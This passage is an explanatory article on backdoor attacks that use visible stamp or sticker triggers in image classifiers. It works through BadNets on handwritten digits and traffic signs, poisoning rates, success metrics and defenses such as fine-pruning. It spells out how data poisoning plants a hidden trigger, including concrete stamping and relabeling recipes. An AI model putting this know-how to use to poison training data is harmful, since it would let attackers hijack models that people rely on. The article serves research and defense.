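# Visible patch and stamp triggers in image classifier backdoors

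## What a stamped trigger is and how it gets into a classifier

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The backdoored model labels ordinary pictures about as well as a clean one, but when a picture carries a secret mark, called the trigger, the model outputs a class the attacker chose. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) gives the example of a face recognizer that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a particular symbol appears on or near the face. The oldest and most studied trigger is a stamp, which is a small visible patch, sticker or logo that replaces the pixels in one region of the picture, usually the same region every time. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack and tested it first on handwritten digits. According to *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), almost all later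 attacks that tamper with training data build on that method. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan" and a backdoored model a "trojaned model."

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is its answer. The picture is given as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and color channel, so a 32×32 color picture becomes 3,072 numbers. A neural network computes the probabilities through layers of arithmetic that use many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program runs labeled pictures through the network, uses a loss function to measure how far the probabilities are from the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. The developer then checks accuracy on pictures held back from training. The labels alone determine what counts as a dog or a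 stop sign, so an attacker has reason to tamper with them.

A few pixels in a corner can change the output of such a function. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images since about 2012, the first layers consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, 5×5 pixels in the digit classifier of Gu and colleagues, which the network applies at every position in the picture. It produces a high number wherever the pixels underneath match its pattern. Early layers respond to edges and patches of color, and later layers combine those responses into larger shapes. A stamp of 3×3 pixels fits entirely under one early filter. The last layers combine signals from the whole picture, so a strong enough signal from one corner can change the answer even if the rest of the picture shows a truck.

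A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square tiles, turns each tile into a vector of numbers with a code for its position, and then updates every tile's vector with a weighted mixture of all the others. The contents of a corner tile can therefore influence every other tile's vector from the first layer on. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, includes a transformer with tiles of 16×16 pixels among its four test networks. A 3×3 stamp on that network's input falls inside one tile or overlaps up to four.

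### Stamping and training

Wang and colleagues wrote the act of stamping as a formula that now serves for most of the field:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the original picture and x′ the stamped one. Δ is the pattern, a grid of colors the same size as the picture, and m is the mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much the pattern replaces the picture at each pixel. For a stamp, the mask is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. A pixel of brightness 0.3 becomes 1 under a white patch (Δ = 1) and stays at 0.3 outside it. With a mask value of 0.2, a pixel of brightness 0.3 under the same white pattern would become 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44, a faint tint. Stamps don't need mask values between 0 and 1, but Wang and colleagues allowed them because a smoothly adjustable mask lets an optimizer search a trained model for its trigger, which is the idea behind trigger inversion.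 *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, a survey by Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), also covers triggers that spread over the whole picture, such as a faint image of Hello Kitty blended into it, and triggers that differ from one picture to the next.

To get the stamp into the classifier, the attacker stamps randomly chosen training pictures and changes their labels to the target class, which is the class the backdoored model is meant to output when the trigger is present. Training then runs as usual on the full set, including the altered pictures. The stamped, relabeled pictures are called poisoned images, and their share of the training set is the poisoning rate.

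For example, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, has 50,000 training pictures of 32×32 pixels, split evenly into ten classes. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker stamps 500 pictures. A 3×3 stamp covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in each, or 0.9%. If the target class is "airplane" and the 500 pictures are drawn at random, about 50 are already airplanes and the attacker relabels the other 450. The airplane class then holds about 5,450 pictures, 500 of them stamped. Most of the stamped pictures show other things, such as frogs, ships and trucks, and have only the nine stamped pixels in common, so the network can lower its loss on them by tying those pixels to "airplane". *DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detection, describes the learned trigger as "a strong feature of the target label".

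Li and colleagues express the same training run as a single objective, the average error on clean pictures plus λ times the average error on stamped ones. For BadNets, λ is the number of stamped pictures divided by the number of clean ones, which in the example is 500/49,500, or about 0.01. Ordinary training counts every picture once, so the backdoor becomes a side task with about a hundredth of the weight of the main one, without anyone having to set λ.

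Researchers calculate the poisoning rate in different ways. Gu and colleagues added stamped copies to the training set and left the originals in, so the network also trained on each of those pictures unstamped and correctly labeled. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, replaced the originals to keep the size of the set constant. Dunnett and colleagues define their ratio as poisoned pictures over clean ones. With 5,000 stamped pictures and a 50,000-picture set, replacement gives a share of 10%, addition gives 9.1%, and the ratio to clean pictures after replacement is 11.1%. At 1% the differences disappear with rounding, but at the high rates of some early experiments they are worth checking before comparing two papers.

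Changing the labels makes the attack easier to detect, because a person who looks through the data may notice a frog labeled "airplane". Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, call such attacks dirty-label. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures keep plausible labels, but it is harder to make the network rely on the trigger.

### Two kinds of attacker

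Gu and colleagues considered a customer who sends a network design to an outside firm for training and gets the weights back. The customer does not fully trust the firm, so they test the model on held-out pictures and accept it only if accuracy reaches an agreed level. A malicious trainer can do nearly anything except change the architecture, which the customer specified. They can add stamped pictures, alter the learning rate, or even write weights by hand. The customer's test does not catch the backdoor because the held-out pictures carry no stamp. Gu and colleagues used some of the trainer's freedom in some of their digit experiments, where they had to change the step size and the batch size before training would converge.

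Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who can only slip a small number of pictures into the training data and does not know the network's design or the rest of the data. This attacker could be an insider on a company's data-collection team or a stranger who contributes to a crowdsourced dataset.

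The surveys separate these two positions, which Dunnett and colleagues call "data poisoning" and "outsourced training". They and Wu and colleagues both classify BadNets as data poisoning, although BadNets gives the attacker control of the whole training run. That classification seems right insofar as the method needs only altered data. But because the original experiments also changed the step size, they do not quite prove that an attacker who could only alter the data would always have succeeded.

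Li and colleagues add the case of a user who downloads a finished model, and point out that power shifts from defender to attacker from one case to the next. An attack that works through the data alone also works for someone who controls training. Defenders who hold the training set can search it for stamped pictures. Those who get only a finished model can still examine and repair its weights. Those who merely pay for access to someone else's model can only screen its inputs, for example by disturbing each picture many times and checking whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant (an input perturbation test).

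### Label rules and success rates

The attacker also decides which classes the stamp affects. *DeBackdoor* describes this with a function φ that takes a picture's true class and returns the class the attacker wants:

- All-to-one: φ returns the target class t whatever the true class. Every stamped picture becomes an airplane.
- All-to-all: each class goes to a different one. Gu and colleagues turned digit i into digit i + 1, so a stamped 3 comes out as a 4.
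- Source-specific: the stamp is meant to work on one class or a few chosen ones and to leave the others alone. With a single source class this is a one-to-one rule, such as stop signs into speed-limit signs.

The source-specific rule is hard to enforce because the model tends to learn the stamp itself as a cue for the target class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) therefore reports "collateral damage" for such attacks, which is the share of stamped images from classes other than the source classes and the target that the model still assigns to the target. If that share is high, the attacker has in practice built an all-to-one backdoor.

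Two numbers summarize an attack. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test pictures without the trigger, and it should match that of a model trained without the backdoor, or the customer will notice. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of stamped test pictures to which the model gives the attacker's label. Wang and colleagues, for example, backdoored a German traffic-sign classifier with an ASR of 97.4% and a clean accuracy of 96.5%, compared with 96.8% for the same classifier without the backdoor.

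For an all-to-one attack, the careful definition of ASR is the one in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025):

ASR = P( prediction on x′ is t, given that the true class y is not t )

The attack success rate should exclude pictures that already belong to the target class, because a network with no backdoor labels most of those as the target anyway. For example, the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures, and if the target is "airplane", 1,000 of them already belong to it. Wu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93.65% for a network with no backdoor. If the stamp does not affect this network and its mistakes fall evenly across the classes, it labels about 937 airplanes correctly and calls about 64 other pictures airplanes. Its attack success rate is then 10% over all 10,000 pictures, but 0.7% over the 9,000 that are not airplanes.

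Abbasi and colleagues' survey defines ASR over the whole test set, including images that already belong to the target class. This hardly matters for strong attacks, since a true ASR of 95% on ten-class data becomes about 95.5%. It matters much more near zero, where one looks to see whether a weak trigger failed or a defense worked. Many of the failed attacks that Abad and colleagues report on ten-class data have an ASR of around 10%, while failures on a 200-class dataset are near 0%. Counting the target class would produce this pattern, so a reader should probably take 10% on the ten-class data to mean that the attack had no effect.

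Wu and colleagues also measure robust accuracy, the share of stamped pictures that still get their true label. They note that robust accuracy and the ASR can sum to at most 1. This too holds only if pictures from the target class are excluded, since a stamped airplane labeled "airplane" would otherwise count toward both. The sum is often below 1 because the classifier may label a stamped frog as neither frog nor airplane. A defense can therefore stop the classifier from giving the attacker's label without restoring the correct one.

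### Size by side and size by area

Trigger sizes are easy to confuse because authors report them in two ways. Some give the stamp's width as a share of the picture's width, and others give its area as a share of the picture's area. For a square stamp on a square picture, the area share is the square of the width share, so it is much smaller. Abad and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures to 128×128 pixels and used stamps with sides 4%, 6% and 8% as long as the picture's. The largest is about 10×10 pixels and covers about 0.6% of the area. On the original 32×32 grid it would be less than three pixels wide, a little smaller than the 3×3 patch in the worked example.

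Wang and colleagues measure stamp size by area. They describe their own stamps as roughly 1% of the picture, although the true figure reaches 2% for the smallest pictures. They also examined a face recognizer that another team had backdoored with a square stamp 59 pixels wide, which covers 7% of the picture's area (3,481 of 50,176 pixels).

| Stamp | Picture | Share of side | Share of area |
|---|---|---|---|
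| 3×3, worked example | 32×32 | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| 4×4, Wang and colleagues, digits | 28×28 | 14.3% | 2.0% |
| About 10×10, Abad and colleagues, largest | 128×128 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 24×24, Wang and colleagues, faces | 224×224 | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| 59×59, face recognizer from another team | 224×224 | 26.3% | 6.9% |

Read carelessly, a 7% stamp sounds smaller than an 8% one. Here it takes up more than ten times as much of its picture.

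### Why a stamp is not an adversarial example

A backdoor is a feature that someone deliberately puts into a model. Adversarial examples, by contrast, attack models trained honestly on sound data. They are pictures with small, calculated changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier go wrong. Gu and colleagues describe them as "bugs in non-malicious models".

Wang and colleagues also distinguish triggers from adversarial changes by writing that an adversarial change is specific to one picture and fails on others, while one trigger works on all. This distinction does not hold in general, because Gu and colleagues already cite work on universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a model on many different pictures and even carry over between network designs. A visible sticker does not prove that a network has a backdoor either, since another team had designed stickers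 before *BadNets* that made a network without one misread stop signs.

In an adversarial attack on a cleanly trained model, the attacker must search for a pattern that happens to exploit the model and accept whatever the search finds. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first chooses a pattern, such as a yellow square or a flower, and training fits the model to it. Gu and colleagues therefore expected backdoors to remain a threat even if adversarial examples were solved, since neural networks are meant to recognize properties of inputs and treat them specially.

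## BadNets on handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues first tried their attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The classifier has to identify the digit in each 28×28 grayscale image, which shows a bright digit on a dark background. Gu and colleagues call the task a "toy" benchmark and concede that a backdoored digit classifier poses little threat, but they chose it because it is easier to see how a backdoor works in a small network trained on a simple task.

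### The network and the two triggers

Gu and colleagues used a standard convolutional network for MNIST and left its design unchanged. The first layer applies 16 filters of 5×5 pixels and produces 16 grids of 24×24 numbers. A pooling step then averages each 2×2 block, shrinking the grids to 12×12. A second layer of 32 filters and another pooling step leave 32 grids of 4×4, or 512 numbers. Two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn these into 512 new numbers and then into ten probabilities. After both filter layers and the first fully connected layer, a function called ReLU replaces negative values with zero. These sizes give the network about 281,000 adjustable weights. Trained on clean data, it classifies 99.5% of digits correctly.

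Gu and colleagues used either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels as the trigger, in the bottom-right corner of the image. Abad and colleagues list the pattern as four pixels in a table of earlier attacks. One pixel is 0.13% of the image and four are 0.5%, so both triggers are smaller by area than any of the stamps compared earlier.

They chose the corner because it is always dark in clean images, which they checked. No ordinary digit could therefore set off the backdoor by accident. The corner is dark because the makers of MNIST scaled each digit to fit a 20×20 box and centered it by its mass in the 28×28 frame, which usually leaves a margin of about four pixels on each side.

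The layer sizes also limit how far a mark in that margin can reach. A pixel in the last four rows and columns affects only one cell in each of the final 4×4 grids, so a trigger there can change only 32 of the 512 numbers that enter the first fully connected layer. That layer is therefore the earliest point at which the network can combine the trigger with the whole digit.

### One network doing the work of three

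An attacker who could design the network freely would have an easy job. Gu and colleagues imagine one network that reads the digit, a second that looks only for the trigger, and a merging layer that passes on the first network's answer unless the second reports a trigger, in which case it outputs the attacker's class. For the all-to-all attack, which turns every digit i into i + 1, they imagine two copies of the digit reader, one with its labels shifted, and a third network that picks between them:

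output(x) = f(x) if x has no trigger, and g(x) if it has one

Here f is the ordinary digit reader and g is the copy with shifted labels. Each part is simple, because digit reading was a solved problem and detecting a bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark takes one comparison.

The attacker can't deliver such a machine, because the customer specified the architecture. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether the ordinary network could learn to do the work of all three. The poisoned training data contains stamped and unstamped digits with their labels, but no instructions for dividing the work this way. Training adjusts the weights to fit both kinds of digit.

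### Ninety single-target attacks

In a single-target attack, the attacker wants the network to classify stamped images of one digit i as another digit j. Gu and colleagues trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs, with the single pixel as the trigger. For the attack from 1 to 5, for example, they added stamped 1s labeled 5 to the training set.

On clean images, the backdoored networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest network and in some cases 0.05 points below it. In a 2019 expanded version of the paper, Gu and colleagues report a range of 0.45% to 0.67%, against 0.5% for the honest network. On 10,000 test images, that is 45 to 67 mistakes, compared with 50. Chance alone would move a count of 50 by about seven either way, so most of this spread is within chance variation.

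A customer who required 99% accuracy on clean images would have accepted all 90 backdoored networks. A 99.5% requirement would have rejected some of them, but also some networks without a backdoor.

The highest error on stamped images was 0.09%, for the attack meant to make the network classify 1s as 5s. Error is measured against the attacker's label, so a low figure means the attack worked. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones, and one mistake among them gives an error of 0.09%, so the least successful of the 90 attacks may have failed on only one image.

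These figures cover only stamped images of the source digit, so they don't measure whether the stamp also causes errors on other digits, such as a 7 classified as a 5 in the attack from 1 to 5.

Even a linear classifier can learn to send every stamped digit to one class. It scores each class with a weighted sum of the pixel values and picks the class with the highest score. If a corner pixel is always dark in clean images, its value there is zero, so the weight on it can take any value without changing any prediction on those images. Suppose the score for 5 never trails the winning score by more than 20 on clean images. A weight of 21 from the corner pixel to class 5 then sends every image with a fully lit corner (value 1) to 5.

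In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) develop a theory of this kind of spare room. They define memorization capacity as the number of extra groups of inputs, outside the ordinary data, that a type of classifier can label in any way while still answering correctly on the ordinary data. They describe the result of a backdoor attack as "learning two classifiers in one", much as in the parallel-network picture. For two-class problems and a learner that minimizes its training error, they prove that a backdoor attack is possible if this capacity, counted over the images the trigger can produce, is at least one, and impossible if it is zero.

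For a linear classifier, the capacity is at least d − s if the data use only s of the d available dimensions. The corner of MNIST images seems to be an example, because a pixel that is always dark is a dimension the data do not use. If the data fill a convex region and the classifier is a plane through the origin, the capacity is zero, and no trigger that does not change the true labels can work.

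Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, came close to testing the linear case directly. They stamped a 3×3 white square into the bottom-right corner of MNIST digits and relabeled those images as 0. They then trained three classifiers other than deep networks: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which score classes by weighted sums, and a random forest, which takes a vote of 100 decision trees. With 5% of 8,000 training images stamped, the attack success rates were 98.6%, 99.6% and 100%. No classifier lost more than about 1.2 points of clean accuracy on MNIST at any poisoning rate up to 20%.

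Rescaling each pixel by its standard deviation probably helped the two linear models. A pixel lit in 5% of the training images and dark in the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a lit corner pixel reaches the model at more than four standard deviations above its average. The study is small and uses one random seed, but its results are uniform enough to show that a digit classifier does not have to be a deep network to be fooled by a corner stamp. The 90 single-target attacks are therefore weak evidence on whether one network can do the work of three.

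### Why the all-to-all attack is harder

In the all-to-all attack, the network must classify a stamped 3 as a 4 and a stamped 7 as an 8. The trigger alone doesn't determine the output, so the network has to recognize the digit, detect the trigger and combine the two.

A linear classifier cannot learn to read every stamped digit as the next one, with 9 becoming 0. The corner is always dark in clean images, so the stamp adds a fixed amount to each class's score, whatever the digit. Call these amounts c₀ to c₉. If the classifier reads a clean 3 correctly, its score for 3 is higher than its score for 4, so the stamp can turn the 3 into a 4 only if c₄ exceeds c₃ by more than that lead. In the same way, c₅ must be larger than c₄, and so on up to c₉, and c₀ must be larger than c₉ for a stamped 9 to become a 0. Together these conditions require c₀ to be larger than itself, so for at least one digit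 the attack fails on every image that the classifier read correctly before stamping.

The network can escape this contradiction because of the ReLU step between its two fully connected layers. For example, let e be the evidence that the image shows a 3, on a scale from 0 to 10, and let d be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. Two units in the first fully connected layer could compute:

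A = ReLU(e − 10d)

B = ReLU(e + 10d − 10)

Unit A equals e without the trigger and zero with it, and unit B does the reverse. If A feeds the output for 3 and B feeds the output for 4, the network needs to recognize the digit only once, and the trigger determines whether that result supports 3 or 4. Ten digits would need 20 such units, and the layer has 512. Gu and colleagues did not establish that their network works like this, but the sketch shows that the architecture has more than enough units to do so.

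Training did find a solution. The table gives the error in percent for each digit, again measured against the attacker's label on stamped images.

| Digit | Backdoored network, stamped | Backdoored network, clean | Honest network, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
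| 6 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

On clean digits, the backdoored network did as well as the normally trained one. Its average error was lower by two or three images in 10,000, a difference too small to be meaningful. On stamped digits, it gave the attacker's label more than 99% of the time.

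In the single-target attacks, the error on stamped images was at most 0.09%, far below the roughly 0.5% error on clean digits. One would expect this if the trigger determines the output and the network hardly needs to recognize the digit. In the all-to-all attack, the error on stamped images was 0.56%, close to the 0.48% on clean digits. A network that misreads a sloppy 9 will presumably misread it when it is stamped too, and then shift the wrong digit, so misreading could account for nearly all of the error on stamped images. The 9s fit this account, with the highest error both clean and stamped. The 2s fit it less well, since their error rises from 0.29% to 0.78%, although that is only about five more images.

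### Filters that respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues then displayed the 16 first-layer filters of the all-to-all networks as images, for both the single-pixel trigger and the pattern. In both networks, some filters appeared to be dedicated to recognizing the trigger.

A filter could detect an isolated bright pixel without responding to pen strokes, even though the network applies it at every position in the image. For example, it could have a weight of 1 at one point and −1 at the points next to it. Over an isolated bright pixel, it gives 1. Inside a pen stroke, the neighboring pixels are also bright, so the negative weights outweigh the positive one and ReLU turns the result into zero. An isolated pixel doesn't look like anything a pen produces, so it is a convenient trigger for a network that classifies handwriting.

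Gu and colleagues took the dedicated filters as a sign that only a few units in the deeper layers would carry the trigger's signal. Their evidence for the digit networks is visual. They did not switch the filters off to see whether the backdoor disappeared, so this evidence doesn't show whether the attack depends on them. In their traffic-sign networks, they found no such filters in the first layer but did find dedicated units in the last convolutional layer.

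### The share of poisoned images

BadNets also varied the number of stamped images in the training set. As their share rose, the error on clean images went up and the error on stamped images went down. The plot in the 2019 version has points at 10%, 33% and 50%, and its error scale runs only from 0.5% to 1.1%, so both changes are small.

The shares of 33% and 50% arise because Gu and colleagues added stamped copies to the training set and kept the originals. Stamping half of the 60,000 training images gives 30,000 stamped images out of 90,000, or 33%, and stamping all of them gives 60,000 out of 120,000, or 50%. Clean accuracy probably suffers more at the higher shares because clean images make up less of the training set, falling from nine tenths at the 10% share to half at the 50% share.

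The attack succeeded at 10%, the lowest share in the plot, which the 2019 version calls "relatively small". That is still more than 6,000 altered pictures, which suits a trainer who controls the whole data set better than an outsider who can add only a few files. The experiment doesn't show where the attack starts to fail. In Manoj and Blum's theory, the number of poisoned images an attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data, so the necessary share could be very small on a large data set. Later experiments succeeded with far smaller shares.

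### What an easy dataset can show

In the all-to-all attack, a network with a fixed, ordinary architecture learned to read digits, detect a mark and change its answer accordingly, which answers the question Gu and colleagues posed. Its accuracy on clean images did not reveal the backdoor. One clear example on an easy dataset is enough to show that this can happen. The 90 single-target attacks, each a separate training run, add some assurance that the result was not a fluke.

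The attack may be harder on other kinds of images, because in the handwritten digits nothing else ever appeared in the corner where the trigger was placed. In a color photograph, the bottom-right corner may show a white wall or a patch of sky, where a single white pixel would not stand out. The network would then have to tell the trigger from ordinary content, and some clean pictures might activate the backdoor.

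Khan and Abusager also ran their attack on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing that often reaches the edge of the frame. Their lowest success rate there was 96.7%, for logistic regression with 5% of the images stamped, compared with 98.6% on the digits. All their other Fashion-MNIST results were above 98%. This suggests that an empty corner helps but isn't necessary, at least when every stamped image goes to the same class and the stamp is a solid 3×3 square. They did not try an all-to-all rule.

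The digit experiments also didn't test whether the network could recognize the trigger in other positions. The trigger always appeared in the same place, at the same size and full brightness, whereas a sticker on a real object varies in size, angle and lighting between photographs. When Gu and colleagues moved on to stickers on traffic signs, their networks misread a little over 90% of stamped stop signs as the attacker intended, compared with near-perfect rates on digits.

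## Stickers on street signs

In their second experiment, Gu and colleagues used pictures of traffic signs from a car-mounted camera. In these pictures, a sign and any sticker on it can be near or far, tilted, and almost anywhere in the frame. This task requires a detector, a program that finds and labels the signs.

### The detector and its stickers

The detector was Faster R-CNN, a standard design that Gu and colleagues left unchanged. Five convolutional layers turn the picture into 256 grids of numbers. A small network uses these grids to propose rectangles that might contain an object. For each rectangle, a pooling step reduces the matching part of every grid to 6×6 numbers. Three fully connected layers use these 9,216 numbers to predict whether the rectangle contains a traffic sign and, if so, which kind.

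Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, each with a label and a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the sign. They used three broad classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

BadNets tested three stickers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and sat at the bottom of the sign. The researchers pasted the stickers into the photographs digitally, using each sign's bounding box to place and scale them. The data did not include the angle of each sign, so the stickers did not tilt with the signs.

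For each sticker, they trained one network to label stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs (the single-target attack) and another to give any stickered sign a wrong label chosen at random (the random-target attack). As with the digits, they added the altered images to the training set and kept the originals.

### Stop signs that become speed limits

The table gives the single-target results as accuracy in percent. The last row is the share of stickered stop signs that the network labeled as speed limits.

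| Test images | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average, clean | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

All three attacks worked more than 90% of the time. Many of the failures may be ordinary detection errors, because even a detector without the backdoor gets only about nine in ten signs without stickers right. If a detector misses a sign, the sticker can't change its label.

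Gu and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by less than 1%. This is true of the averages for the yellow square and the flower, but the bomb network lost 2.9 points. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, by 5.4 points for the yellow square, 12.0 for the bomb and 3.6 for the flower. The average evidently weights the classes by their size, since all four averages fit a test set of roughly 30% stop signs, 23% speed limits and 47% warnings. A drop on speed limits therefore lowers the average by less than a quarter as much, and for the flower network a gain of 2.1 points on warning signs more than offset it. A customer who set an accuracy requirement for each class might have rejected the bomb network.

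But the backdoor may not have caused that drop. In notes that accompany their code, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg give results from a slightly different implementation and split of the data. In this version, the honest network scored 83.3% on clean speed-limit signs, and the backdoored ones scored 82.1%, 84.1% and 84.1%. The honest network's score moved by five points between the two versions, more than the flower network's drop and nearly as much as the yellow square's. Accuracy on this class seems to depend a good deal on the split and the training run. A shift of that size can't explain the bomb network's 12-point loss, but that loss did not recur in the second version, so it may also be an accident of one run.

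The same notes include a control missing from the paper's table. The clean network classified fewer than 1.5% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, compared with 90.9% to 92.1% for the backdoored networks, so the sticker alone does not account for the misclassification.

### Random wrong answers

In the random-target attack, Gu and colleagues wanted only to destroy accuracy whenever the sticker was present. They report results for the yellow square:

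| Test images | Honest, clean | Backdoored, clean | Honest, stickered | Backdoored, stickered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 87.8 | 87.8 | 81.3 | 0.8 |
| Speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 83.2 | 72.6 | 0.8 |
| Warning signs | 91.0 | 87.1 | 87.2 | 1.9 |
| Average | 90.0 | 86.4 | 82.0 | 1.3 |

(The honest network's accuracy on clean stop signs is 89.7% in the earlier table and 87.8% here. The average of 90.0% fits 89.7%, so 87.8% is probably a slip.)

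The honest network serves as a control because the yellow square hides part of the sign, which can lower accuracy even without a backdoor. The square reduced the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, with the largest loss on speed limits. The backdoored network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. Obstruction can explain about eight points of that drop, and the backdoor must account for the rest.

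An accuracy of 1.3% is also far below the roughly 33% expected if the sticker only made the network guess among the three classes. To be wrong almost every time, the network has to recognize the sign and then avoid the correct label. The task therefore resembles the all-to-all attack on the digits, in which the network also had to combine the trigger with the true class.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, repeated this attack with 6,889 training images and 1,724 test images. They added a stickered copy of every training image, so half of the enlarged set was poisoned. Their network had a clean accuracy of 85% and an attack success rate of about 99%. They defined success for this attack as

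1 − (accuracy on stickered signs) / (accuracy on clean signs)

By this measure, the backdoored network of Gu and colleagues scores 1 − 1.3/86.4, or 98.5%. Their network without a backdoor still scores 1 − 82.0/90.0, or 8.9%. The lowest success rate to expect for this attack is therefore about 9%, and a defense that reached it would have removed the backdoor completely.

### One photograph of a real sign

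Real stickers can curl, fade and catch the light, unlike stickers pasted into images digitally. To test a real one, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They made sure no cars were in the area and removed the note afterwards.

The 95% is the probability the network assigned to its own answer for this picture, not an estimate of how often the attack would work on other pictures. One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate. The photograph shows that a network trained only on stickers pasted into images can respond to a paper one. Gu and colleagues give no results for other distances, angles or lighting, or for the same sign without the note. However, the clean network's low rate in the rerun makes it unlikely that the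 note would have fooled a detector without a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues describe the photograph as the first physical demonstration of a backdoor attack on traffic-sign detection. Later researchers ran larger physical tests. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) covers 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with seven everyday objects as triggers, and reports that such attacks can succeed very often if the attacker configures them carefully. In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (2024), Doan, Nguyen and colleagues tested triggers on eight kinds of real road sign, including stop signs that the detector misclassified as 110 km/h signs.

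The evidence on pasted triggers is less favorable to the attacker. According to *BadDet+* (2026), Doan and colleagues showed that attacks trained on synthetic triggers transfer poorly to the physical world, including to traffic signs. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) criticizes earlier attacks on detectors on similar grounds. Gu and colleagues scaled their stickers to the sign, which imitates some of the effect of distance. Even so, the Post-it photograph is probably better read as one successful attack than as a typical result.

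### Neurons that fire only for the sticker

In the digit networks, some first-layer filters appeared to respond only to the trigger. Gu and colleagues looked for such filters in the traffic-sign networks and found none. They think this is partly because the signs, and so the stickers, appear at many sizes and angles. Each first-layer filter in these networks covers 7×7 pixels. A distant sticker might fit within that area, but a near one would fill it with plain yellow, which is also a common color on American warning signs. No single small pattern would identify the sticker in both cases. Gu and colleagues suggest that the network instead detects the sticker using several layers, as it does other large shapes.

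BadNets reports a trace of the sticker in the network's fifth and last convolutional layer. The paper compares each neuron's average output over clean images with its average over stickered images, and three groups of neurons stand out. According to the paper, these neurons fire if and only if the sticker is present, and the sticker does not affect the others.

The averages alone don't show that the backdoor depends on these neurons, so Liu and colleagues removed neurons from the same layer of their own network, starting with those least active on clean images. The first removals had little effect, because many neurons were inactive on both clean and stickered images. Once they had removed enough, the attack success rate dropped sharply. They stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%, at which point the success rate had dropped from 98% to 35%. Most of the backdoor therefore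 depended on neurons that ordinary signs barely activate. Some of it survived, since 35% is well above the roughly 9% that obstruction alone would produce.

Retraining on clean images did much less, lowering the attack's success rate only from 99% to 92%. Liu and colleagues explain that training changes a weight only when some input activates its neuron. Retraining on clean signs doesn't change the weights of the neurons that respond to the sticker, because clean signs don't activate those neurons.

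### Retraining on Swedish signs

In transfer learning, a developer downloads a network that someone else has trained, keeps its convolutional layers, which respond to shapes that are useful for many tasks, and retrains only the fully connected layers on new data. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether a backdoor in the downloaded network would survive the retraining.

A downloaded network would be easy to tamper with. The Caffe Model Zoo is a popular collection of trained networks, where users can check a file against its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, if one is published. Gu and colleagues found 27 description pages there, and 20 of them listed no checksum. The page for one popular model listed a checksum that did not match the model's file, and none of the 25 comments on the page mentioned this.

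The experiment simulated an unsuspecting user who adapted a backdoored US network, apparently the random-target one, to Swedish signs. This user enlarged the output layer from three classes to the five in a Swedish data set (information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other), then retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. For comparison, the experiment repeated these steps with a US network without a backdoor.

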